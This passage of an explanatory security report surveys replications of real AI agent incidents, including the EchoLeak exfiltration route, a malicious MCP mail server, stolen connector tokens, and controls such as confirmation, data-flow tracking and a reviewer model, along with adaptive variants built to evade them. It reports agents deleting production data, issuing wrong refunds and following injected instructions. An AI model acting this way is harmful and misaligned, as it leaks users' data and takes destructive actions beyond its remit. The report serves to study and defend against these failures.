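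Of the causes in this section, unchecked authority led to harm most often for four of the five models, with rates from 29% to 44% across all five. Harm rates for wrong targets varied less, from 17% to 21%. The models differed most in replications where the agent broke an explicit rule. Neither GPT model caused harm in any of these runs, while the other three did so in 23% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced 89% of the 108 replications. That figure covers reported mistakes that at least one model could make, with some help. The five current models caused harm in 57 replications, and this rate of just over half is the better figure for those models. The researchers then investigated the other 51. Of these, 23 led to harm when an older or weaker model ran them, including the $441,000 transfer, which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, repeated. Another 16 led to harm after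 changes such as extra turns or a missing detail of the product.

Newer models may do somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident runs on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. The comparison leaves out 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

### Why agents took the harmful step

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm, and differences between models explained 2%, so no model was consistently much safer across the whole collection. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. In the other 39, including the Replit rebuild, some models caused harm and others didn't, so a company facing one particular hazard can still reduce its risk a lot by changing models.

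The agents usually gave no sign of recognising the danger. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already received a tool result showing the hazard. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 runs, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. A model made these judgements, and they cover only two of the five models.

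To find out what would have changed the outcome, the researchers took the replications each model had repeated most reliably, 7 to 11 per model, and changed one thing at a time. Most of these replications involved no attacker.

| Change | Runs that still ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
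| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method that the task doesn't mention | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method that the task names | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note served as a control, since any extra text might change a model's behavior. It was as long as the full warning but barely changed anything, so the warning's content must have made the difference. In the Replit rebuild, the full warning stated that the tests drop the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating the fact without the consequence left harm at 58%, which suggests that the model often had the relevant fact but didn't infer the consequence.

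Restating the rule did much less. One likely reason is that an agent running tests to check a repair doesn't think of them as covered by a rule against changing data. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident. They ran 70 agents, half of which lacked the key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files, none of the 70 agents posted. In a further run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted. The rule failed to stop them, but the run doesn't show that it made matters worse, because the run also included a sentence about scoring that might have encouraged them.

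In a finer experiment on single decisions, the researchers stopped 208 harmful runs just before the harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the original text and five times with each edited version. At least one edit cut the harm by half or more in 118 runs, and a run could count under several causes. Removing the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it was enough in 63 runs. Showing the hazard, either early or just before the step, was enough in 53. Repeating the user's rule was enough in 32, so rules do help in some situations.

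In another 42 runs, the agent saw the hazard immediately before the step and took the step anyway, and no edit made enough difference. All but five of these runs came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that uses either model shouldn't expect a warning to be enough. Only 14 of the 208 runs were slips that the model seldom repeated, so most of the harm would probably have occurred again if someone had restarted the agent.

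People can only warn about hazards they know about. If SaaStr had known that the tests would wipe live data, it could have separated the databases, which is safer than a warning. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company can't remove. For example, the support agent has to issue real refunds, so when another customer has the same name, its refund tool could say so in the order lookup and warn that a refund to the wrong one may be impossible to recover.

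### Incidents that did not reproduce

No model repeated the harm in 12 of the replications, even after the researchers revised the tests. Seven of the 12 concern destructive actions or cloud operations, including versions of the Kiro outage and the DataTalks.Club deletion. The reports of these seven incidents describe the harmful command but little of what came before it, such as the earlier conversation and the tool results. Grigorev's postmortem is unusually detailed, but an experimenter still has to guess what was in the agent's context when it proposed "destroy". In the other five replications, no model took the reported step, in some cases because nothing in the task gave it a reason to. These results neither confirm the reports nor show that they are false.

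The replications that did cause harm also have weaknesses. They run in simulated environments with one simple agent program, whereas commercial products add their own instructions and safeguards. Wang and colleagues compared the simple program with commercial products in only ten replications. Codex CLI and Claude Code caused harm in just one of the ten, in all six runs. In that replication, an agent reorganised documents that Apple's iCloud had moved online. It copied the empty placeholders left on the computer and then deleted the originals. The copies passed the check that the user had specified.

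Results can also depend on how the replication is built. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only six cases. In seven other replications, the control differed from the incident in more than just the hazard, so some of the measured effect may have another cause. Across the whole collection, the difference between incident and control runs is too large for these faults to explain. The harm rate of any single replication is much less certain, and a team assessing its own agent should rebuild the hazard with its own tools and permissions.

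## Incidents caused by attackers

Wang and colleagues attribute ten real-world incidents of harm to an attacker, and only two of these used prompt injection. An attacker can also supply a hostile tool, steal a token that gives access to a company's data, or break into the software around the agent. Some of these attacks don't depend on the model. A model may refuse an instruction hidden in an email, but it can't stop a thief from using a stolen token directly.

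| Attack | Main case | What the model has to do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | EchoLeak (2025) | Follow an instruction in an email | Demonstrated only |
| Untrusted component | postmark-mcp (2025) | Use the tool as usual | Probably realised, extent unknown |
| Stolen delegated access | Salesloft Drift (2025) | Nothing | Realised |
| Ordinary software flaw | OpenClaw and McKinsey's Lilli (2026) | Nothing | Demonstrated only |

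### EchoLeak: from an outsider's email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching her email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI-security company, found a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending the employee a single email. They named it EchoLeak. The data took the following route, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

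1. The outsider's email mentions an ordinary topic, such as leave of absence, and contains an instruction worded as a request to a human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about that topic. Copilot finds the email and adds it to the text the model processes, alongside her internal documents.
3. The model follows the instruction and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
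4. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the data in it over the network. A browser rule blocks unapproved sites, but the request went through an approved Microsoft service that fetched the outside address.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attack got the data out by loading an image. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

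Press reports called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. She did have to ask Copilot about a matching topic, so an attacker had to guess what she would ask.

The evidence that nobody suffered harm comes from Microsoft, Aim and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and then repaired the service on its own servers. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. CISA's assessment, included in the vulnerability record published by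 GCVE (2025), listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication.

Someone may still have used the flaw before the fix. Victims would have had little reason to report anything, and Microsoft didn't say in its statement how it had checked. But Aim showed only that the attack was possible, so the Agent Incident Registry lists it as demonstrated.

The severity scores describe what a successful attack could do, so they don't settle the matter either. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft assumed that the attack crosses from one system into another and can alter some data.

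Wang and colleagues also found that most of the prompt injections researchers demonstrated on shipped products disclosed data (44 of 76), while 27 changed a system without authorisation. Attackers have also used injection for gain. The study cites a press report that a trader posted a message in Morse code, which the chatbot Grok relayed to an agent, and the agent then transferred cryptocurrency.

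### Components that turn hostile

An attacker who injects an instruction has to get the model to do something outside its task, but one who supplies a hostile component can cause harm even when the agent does exactly what its user asked.

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025 an attacker published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's official repository. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

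An agent using the server would have had no sign of this change, because it would have called the same tool with the same text and the customer would still have received the email. If the support agent had used postmark-mcp, the attacker would have received every refund confirmation, along with the customer's name and address.

Postmark confirmed the hidden copying. It said it had no connection with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, also dates the malicious change to version 1.0.16.

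ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package's fifteen clean versions span about two days, rather than the months a patient attacker might spend earning trust. Koi describes developers who relied on the package every day, which seems unlikely in so short a time. A high version count is therefore weak evidence that a package is safe, since an attacker can publish many versions in an afternoon.

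The extent of the theft is also uncertain. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi wrote of thousands of stolen emails. Some of those downloads may never have sent an email, while one busy installation could have sent thousands. The package copied every email an affected user sent, so it probably caused actual harm, but a download count can't show how many people were affected.

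LiteLLM is an open-source library that developers use to connect their software to many model providers, so it often handles the keys to paid accounts. In March 2026 an attacker published builds of it containing code to collect credentials. Kodathala reports about 47,000 downloads in the three hours the builds were available. He took both figures from a company blog, so they are less well supported than the facts about postmark-mcp. Checking the package's name and publisher wouldn't have helped here, because both were genuine.

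Attackers have used the installation instructions of OpenClaw skills to distribute malware. In February 2026 the company that had discovered postmark-mcp reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory. Most came with instructions for the user to install another program first, and that program was malware. The instructions can present this as routine setup, which an agent may carry out without asking. The figure of 341 counts listings, so it indicates how widely attackers tried this method but not how many people installed the malware.

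Victims could have exposed the Postmark impostor by checking Postmark's website, but the altered LiteLLM builds came from the usual source. Approving a component's exact content instead of its name would have flagged the later changes in both packages. It wouldn't have helped with a skill that was malicious from its first version unless someone had read the skill's instructions.

### Stolen delegated access

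Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its customers could connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Drift stored a token for each connection, and anyone with the token could use the connection without a password.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. According to Google's threat-intelligence team, the intruder used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

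Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, confirmed in September that the thief had taken the text of its customer-support cases. It searched that text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It reported no suspicious use of the tokens.

The attackers presented valid tokens to Salesforce, which returned the data those tokens allowed Drift to read. They did not need to trick Drift's model, so a customer could have tested the chat agent against every published prompt injection and learned nothing about this risk.

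The company with the support agent would face a similar risk if its helpdesk vendor ran an assistant that could read every ticket. A thief who stole the vendor's token could read them too, including any passwords customers had pasted in. The company can't fix the vendor's systems, but it can limit which tickets the token can access and delete passwords from old tickets.

Whether Drift counts as an agent incident depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which a thief uses a stolen token directly, because no agent took the harmful action. Kumar and colleagues include cases in which the AI system was the target. The Registry has 69 such records, 29 of which involved realised harm, so a catalogue limited to agents' own actions would omit a good deal of harm.

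### Ordinary software flaws

An agent runs inside ordinary software, whose web pages, databases and login systems can have the same flaws as any other program. For example, a flaw in OpenClaw's control page (CVE-2026-25253) let attackers steal an owner's token with a malicious link. The page took a server address from the link, connected to that server without confirmation, and sent it the token.

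An attacker with the token could control the assistant as its owner could and run commands on the machine. The token also gave access to the setting that required confirmation for risky commands, so the attacker could turn it off. The public evidence for this attack is a demonstration by researchers.

In March 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, said its AI agent had found parts of McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, that required no login. One of them allowed SQL injection, a kind of attack that predates AI agents. CodeWall said this gave it access to tens of millions of chat messages and let it read and change the platform's data.

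That data included the standing instructions for Lilli's model. An attacker could have changed them, without altering the platform's code, to influence the advice McKinsey's consultants received. A flaw in an ordinary database can therefore give an attacker lasting control over an AI system, and a filter that checks users' messages wouldn't detect the change.

McKinsey said it fixed the flaw within hours and that an investigation found no evidence that the researchers or anyone else had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true if CodeWall established what it could reach but did not open client files. The public evidence supports the claim that CodeWall broke in, though CodeWall had a commercial interest in publicising the break-in.

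Kodathala's list of publicly reported production incidents includes two further flaws. One let an attacker run code through widely used MCP software. The other let a configuration in a code repository run when a coding agent opened the repository. Both are scored as severe, but the scores are not evidence that either flaw caused harm.

### Rebuilding the attacks

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 60 attacks on agents using the same method as for the incidents without an attacker. In each replication, the attacker controls only the channel named in the original report, such as an email or a published package. For an injection, the matched control replaces the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length. The table shows the share of runs that ended in harm.

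| Model | Injected instructions (43 replications) | Untrusted components (13) | All attacks (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 62% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 67% | 37% |

In the controls for injections and components, harm occurred in at most 1% of runs, so the attacks account for almost all of it.

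Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with injected instructions but caused harm in 62% of runs with untrusted components. An injected request to send out private data has nothing to do with the user's task, so the model had more chance to refuse it. But the user has asked the agent to install or use the component, and the harmful step is often part of the normal procedure. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three runs of one replication. In all three runs of another, it sent email through a server that, like postmark-mcp, added a hidden recipient.

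However, the component figures depend on the test setup as well as the models. In two replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any agent that sends email causes harm, however carefully it reads. Differences between models are also uncertain, because there are only 13 component replications and each model ran most of them three times. Across the study's other replications, including those with no attacker, harm rates were 14% to 28%.

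Choosing a model that resists injected instructions would reduce the support agent's risk from hostile tickets. It would do little if an update to the courier's MCP server began copying addresses. The company would need to control which version of the server it uses and what data the server receives.

### Is prompt injection receding?

Twelve of the injection replications rebuild exploits that researchers published against real products, including EchoLeak and an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce called ForcedLeak. Across the five models, these caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. This could mean that current models have learned to resist known injections, or that static public examples no longer measure what a determined attacker could do.

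There is some evidence that the models have improved. The researchers revised eight of the twelve exploits and reran them. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, reproduced five of the eight, while the five current models each reproduced zero to four. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the requests in the EchoLeak and GitHub replications and described them as attacks.

Wang and colleagues found little evidence for another possible explanation, that the models recognised famous incidents from their training data. When shown the opening of each of the study's 108 replications, three models named the right incident for only 12. Seven of those 12 led to harm in the main runs, compared with 48 of the other 96. This test wouldn't detect a model that had learned the general style of published attacks without being able to name the incidents.

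The result of 2 in 180 also partly reflects how the researchers built the tests. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 runs with a log, so about a third of those runs did not test the model's resistance. Some replications also lacked a feature that the original attack needed. In four exploits, for example, the real product loaded an image from the agent's answer, which sent the data out without a click. After the researchers restored such details, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced an attack on the notes application Notion.

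The other 31 injection replications, which don't rebuild a published exploit, account for nearly all the harm from injected instructions. Excluding the twelve exploits, the harm rate is more than a third for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more than a quarter for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and still zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would therefore be wrong to say that current models in general resist injection, though some resist this collection well.

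Kodathala also found large differences between models when he tested 15 of them on eight attacks based on the *Agents of Chaos* study. Among the models he tested fully, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably, but the test does show that even an expensive model's behavior needs to be checked.

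Researchers have also kept finding new injection flaws in Copilot. Microsoft's June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that this attack combined prompt injection with web-security flaws and could expose emails and authentication codes. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports another case in August. Both attacks began with a specially made link, and Microsoft fixed both flaws. OECD's summaries are AI-generated, but Microsoft's advisory independently confirms the June flaw.

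These discoveries show why replaying the EchoLeak email is a weak test of the current version of Copilot. An attacker whose old attack fails can look for another one, and studies in which attackers adapt to the defence have bypassed many published protections. The discoveries don't show that Copilot's model has become worse at resisting injection, since the June attack also needed faults in the surrounding software.

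Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Suppose a malicious ticket has a 1% chance of misdirecting the support agent, close to the rate for the twelve exploits. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who opens 100 tickets has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same text may fail every time, but an attacker can change the text after each failure. A low harm rate per run therefore protects much better against mistakes than against an attacker who keeps trying.

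Some current models reject copied public attacks that older models follow, which should reduce harm from attackers who reuse published text. The twelve exploits provide much less evidence about attackers who write new text for a particular agent.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that better training can ever eliminate prompt injection. David C sets out its argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can treat a customer's input strictly as data. A language model cannot separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Training it to favour the developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack harder but does not create a firm boundary.

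David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that companies should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good place to use one. He warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

David C's argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with a firm boundary. Gruss, whose company found EchoLeak, also blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but he told Goldman that redesigning models or the software around them might separate the two. The replications show that attack success rates can vary greatly between models, so the lack of a firm boundary isn't enough to predict how often attacks will succeed. David C's case is strongest where a single successful attack would be unacceptable, because even a very low success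 rate then leaves too much risk.

For such cases, he recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of a discussion involving Willison. After reading a customer's ticket, the support agent could then look up her own order but not another customer's. It could submit a refund request, as she could herself, but a separate system would decide whether to pay by applying the company's refund rules, without using her ticket's text as instructions.

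## Which controls reduce harm, and at what cost

A company can stop a wrong refund at several points. It can withhold the payment key from the agent, delay the payment, ask an employee to approve it, check where the recipient's details came from, have ordinary code inspect the request, or warn the model. The table lists these controls from the agent's permissions to the model's instructions.

| Control | Example for the support agent | Incidents it addresses | Main cost |
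|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission | The database key cannot delete records | Wrong targets, work beyond scope, attacks | Someone else has to do that work |
| Make the action reversible | Refunds wait four hours before payment | Any mistake that staff notice in time | Delay |
| Require confirmation | An employee approves large refunds | Unchecked authority | Staff time and attention |
| Track where data came from | Customer data cannot go to an address taken from a ticket | Prompt injection that leaks data | Blocks some legitimate tasks |
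| Check the tool call | The refund tool rejects amounts above $200 | Known harmful actions, altered tools | Rules to write and maintain |
| Instruct the model | Standing instructions mark tickets as untrusted | Hazards that the company can describe | Little, but the model may ignore them |

### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues added controls to 62 of their 108 replications, taking each control from the incident's report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of the 62, they also wrote an adaptive variant designed to get past the control and cause the same harm. The totals below combine the figures for the five models.

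| Kind of control | Runs that ended in harm | Runs that ended in harm, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Without controls, the same models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs across all 108 replications, so the controls probably prevented much of it. The ranking of controls is less certain because each kind was tested on different incidents. At three runs per model, the 135 runs with confirmation probably cover only about nine replications. The researchers also chose each control knowing what had gone wrong, which a company can't know in advance.

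"Tool-layer checks" include lists of permitted or forbidden actions, spending caps and credentials with limited scope. The adaptive variants mostly succeeded where a check recognised an action by its form. For instance, a rule against one way of sending a file may not cover another. A credential that lacks a permission should be harder to get around by rephrasing, but the totals don't separate credentials from form-based checks, so 98 of 352 is not a failure rate for least privilege.

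### Removing permissions and allowing an undo

Removing a permission helps against both mistakes and attacks, but the team also has to remove credentials the agent could find on its own, as PocketOS's agent did. In the gateway Kodathala built, the agent refers to a credential by name and the gateway supplies it only after approving the call, so an agent that searches its own machine finds no key.

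Removing a permission is harmless if the job never needs it, but removing one the job does need can make the task fail. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested controls on 60 tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. One control, Tool Filter, picks the tools that seem relevant at the start of a task and hides the rest. With GPT-4o, it cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 8%, because it hid tools that later steps needed. The support agent's team should therefore remove the permissions that the assessment of its reach found no ticket requires, rather than have software guess afresh for each ticket.

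An undo also works regardless of what caused the action, provided somebody notices in time. Railway, for example, now applies a 48-hour window to deletions. If refunds wait four hours before payment, staff can cancel a suspicious batch, and customers would hardly notice the delay because refunds often take days to arrive anyway. Delaying every email by four hours, however, would make the support agent much less useful. None of the four kinds of control in the replications is an undo, so the evidence for one comes from incidents such as PocketOS's.

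### Confirmation and approval fatigue

Requiring human confirmation suits incidents involving unchecked authority. The scaffold shows a person the requested call and executes it only if she approves. In the replications, a simulated user approved only actions requested in the task. This user never got tired or distracted, so the result of 0 in 135 shows what an ideal reviewer could prevent.

Human review becomes much less reliable when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%)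 rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have taken less care than usual. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing routine human approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, real reviewers would have to do several times better than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

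Frequent requests also lead people to switch the control off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Plans involve larger decisions, and users reject 39% of those the agent presents for approval. They may simply prefer another approach, but the contrast suggests that users give more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

The effect of confirmation on task completion is harder to establish. In the replications, only one of the five models had a lower completion rate with confirmation.

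| Model | Tasks completed without a control | Tasks completed with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6-luna may have stopped to wait for an answer, or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed. With only 27 confirmed runs, the drop from 40% to 26% could also be chance. The other models' higher rates probably don't mean that confirmation makes tasks easier, because the two columns pool different replications and the confirmed ones may have been easier to complete.

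A company that wants confirmation to work should ask for it rarely and show the reviewer what the action will affect. Alexey Grigorev could not see this when he approved the deletion of his course platform. Someone reviewing a $180 refund, for example, needs to see the order, the customer's earlier refunds and the original ticket, because the agent's summary may contain the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch.

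### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source, and the label follows the data when the agent copies or combines it. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send a customer's account history to an outside address, the instruction's label records the invoice as its source.

1. The software labels the account history as coming from the customer database and the address as coming from an attachment.
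2. The model follows the hidden instruction and requests an email with both.
3. Before the email tool runs, ordinary code reads the labels. A rule allows customer data to go only to an address from the customer database, so the code refuses the call.

The code doesn't have to recognise the hidden text as an attack, so rewording the instruction wouldn't help the attacker. But if two customers have the same name and the agent refunds the wrong one, the labels don't catch the mistake, because both customers' details come from the trusted database. The labels are also hard to maintain once a model has read several sources together, because nobody can tell for certain which source influenced a given sentence.

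CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, reduces this difficulty by separating the plan from the data. As Li and colleagues describe it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program, and an interpreter runs it under strict rules about where data may flow. Text the agent reads later can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL stopped almost every attack and still completed many tasks.

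Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo favours this design, because an agent can plan all but six of its 97 tasks in advance. An agent asked to pay a bill from a named file, for example, knows from the start that it will read the file and send the money. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in first. The researchers combined the tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows results for GPT-4o with seven of the ten controls they tested.

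| Control | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so the model treats it as data | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool results that look like injections | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Uses a different classifier to detect injections | 10% | 1% | 2% |
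| Tool Filter | Hides tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions during the task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Starts from a plan and checks departures from it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Follows a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With CaMeL, the other three models in the main comparison also completed no tasks. No attack succeeded, but the zero in the last column is weak evidence of protection because an agent that never finishes a task gives an attacker little opportunity to cause harm. PIGuard was almost as restrictive because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT offered the best compromise among the controls that stopped nearly all attacks, though it reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed by almost half. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53% of tasks under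 attack, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded.

The benchmark's test conditions put some controls at a disadvantage and favor others. The researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so controls that normally refer doubtful steps to a person could not do so. They used one generic attack by default and mostly report results for older models, because newer ones have probably seen that attack in training. An attacker who wrote new text for each control might succeed much more often than the table suggests.

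Data-flow tracking did better in the replications. GPT-5.6-luna completed 18 of 27 tasks with it, a larger share than with no control. The tasks were different, and the category in the replications covers several techniques besides a fixed program. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn is therefore evidence against fixing the whole plan in advance, but it doesn't show that a company can't label its data.

### Checking the tool call

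A check on the tool call examines each request just before it runs. The simplest checks are fixed limits, such as the $200 ceiling on refunds. Others compare the request with something a person approved earlier.

A replication by Wang and colleagues shows how much it matters what an approval check compares. It rebuilds a flaw in which an MCP tool changes after a user has approved it. When the software remembered only the tool's name, the altered tool inherited the approval, and harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs. The software can instead store a hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the tool's description that changes if even one character does. It recalculates the hash before every call and blocks the tool if the result doesn't match. With this check, harm occurred in none of the 16 runs.

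A hash detects changes only in the data it is calculated from. The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp was in the code, so a hash of the tool's description would have missed it, and only a hash of the whole package would have caught it. The courier's server runs on the courier's machines, so the company can't calculate a package hash for it and also has to limit what it sends there. Harmless updates change a hash too, and someone has to read and approve each one. If updates arrive every day, the reviewer may start approving them without reading them, as the coding testers did.

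A gateway can check who is making a request as well as what it contains. Kodathala tested his gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it blocked all seven calls that served an attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which shows a drawback of using a list of approved payees. With spotlighting instead of the gateway, two attacks succeeded. In a second test, on nine cases from the *Agents of Chaos* study, the gateway stopped all of them, while a policy that ignored the requester's identity stopped four. The samples are small and the results come from the gateway's developer, but the second test supports checking identity in addition to amounts and addresses.

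Fixed rules can't cover every command that a coding agent might write, so some products use a second model to review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer, and text on a web page can't reach it directly. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass determines whether to block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and prompts the user.

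Results for this reviewer vary with the test. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls, so it interrupts far less than a person would.

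Independent testers also attacked Claude Code with prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on. The result is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Instructing the model

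Instructions are the easiest control to add. A company can write a rule into the agent's standing instructions, or use spotlighting to mark a ticket as data. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In the replications with such controls, the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 5 of 120 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 21 of 78. This category of controls also includes a model that monitors the agent's actions, so these figures don't measure written rules alone.

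On AgentDyn, spotlighting only cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 38% to 28%, but it left the model's completion rate almost unchanged. That makes it worth using, though the reduction is too small to justify giving the agent another permission. For incidents without an attacker, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence worked much better than a restated rule.

Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agent security and found no defence that combined strong resistance to attackers, broad coverage, low running cost and the ability to scale. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computation. A company therefore has to combine controls, and should put the strictest ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

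### How official guidance compares

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. It gives the example of a phishing email that causes an agent to download malware.

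The guidance recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets or the deletion of critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also recommends prioritising reversibility and containment over efficiency. Limiting approval to high-risk actions fits the evidence on fatigue, since it keeps the number of requests down. The advice on reversibility fits the PocketOS deletion, though no experiment described here has measured how much harm is prevented by being able to undo an action.

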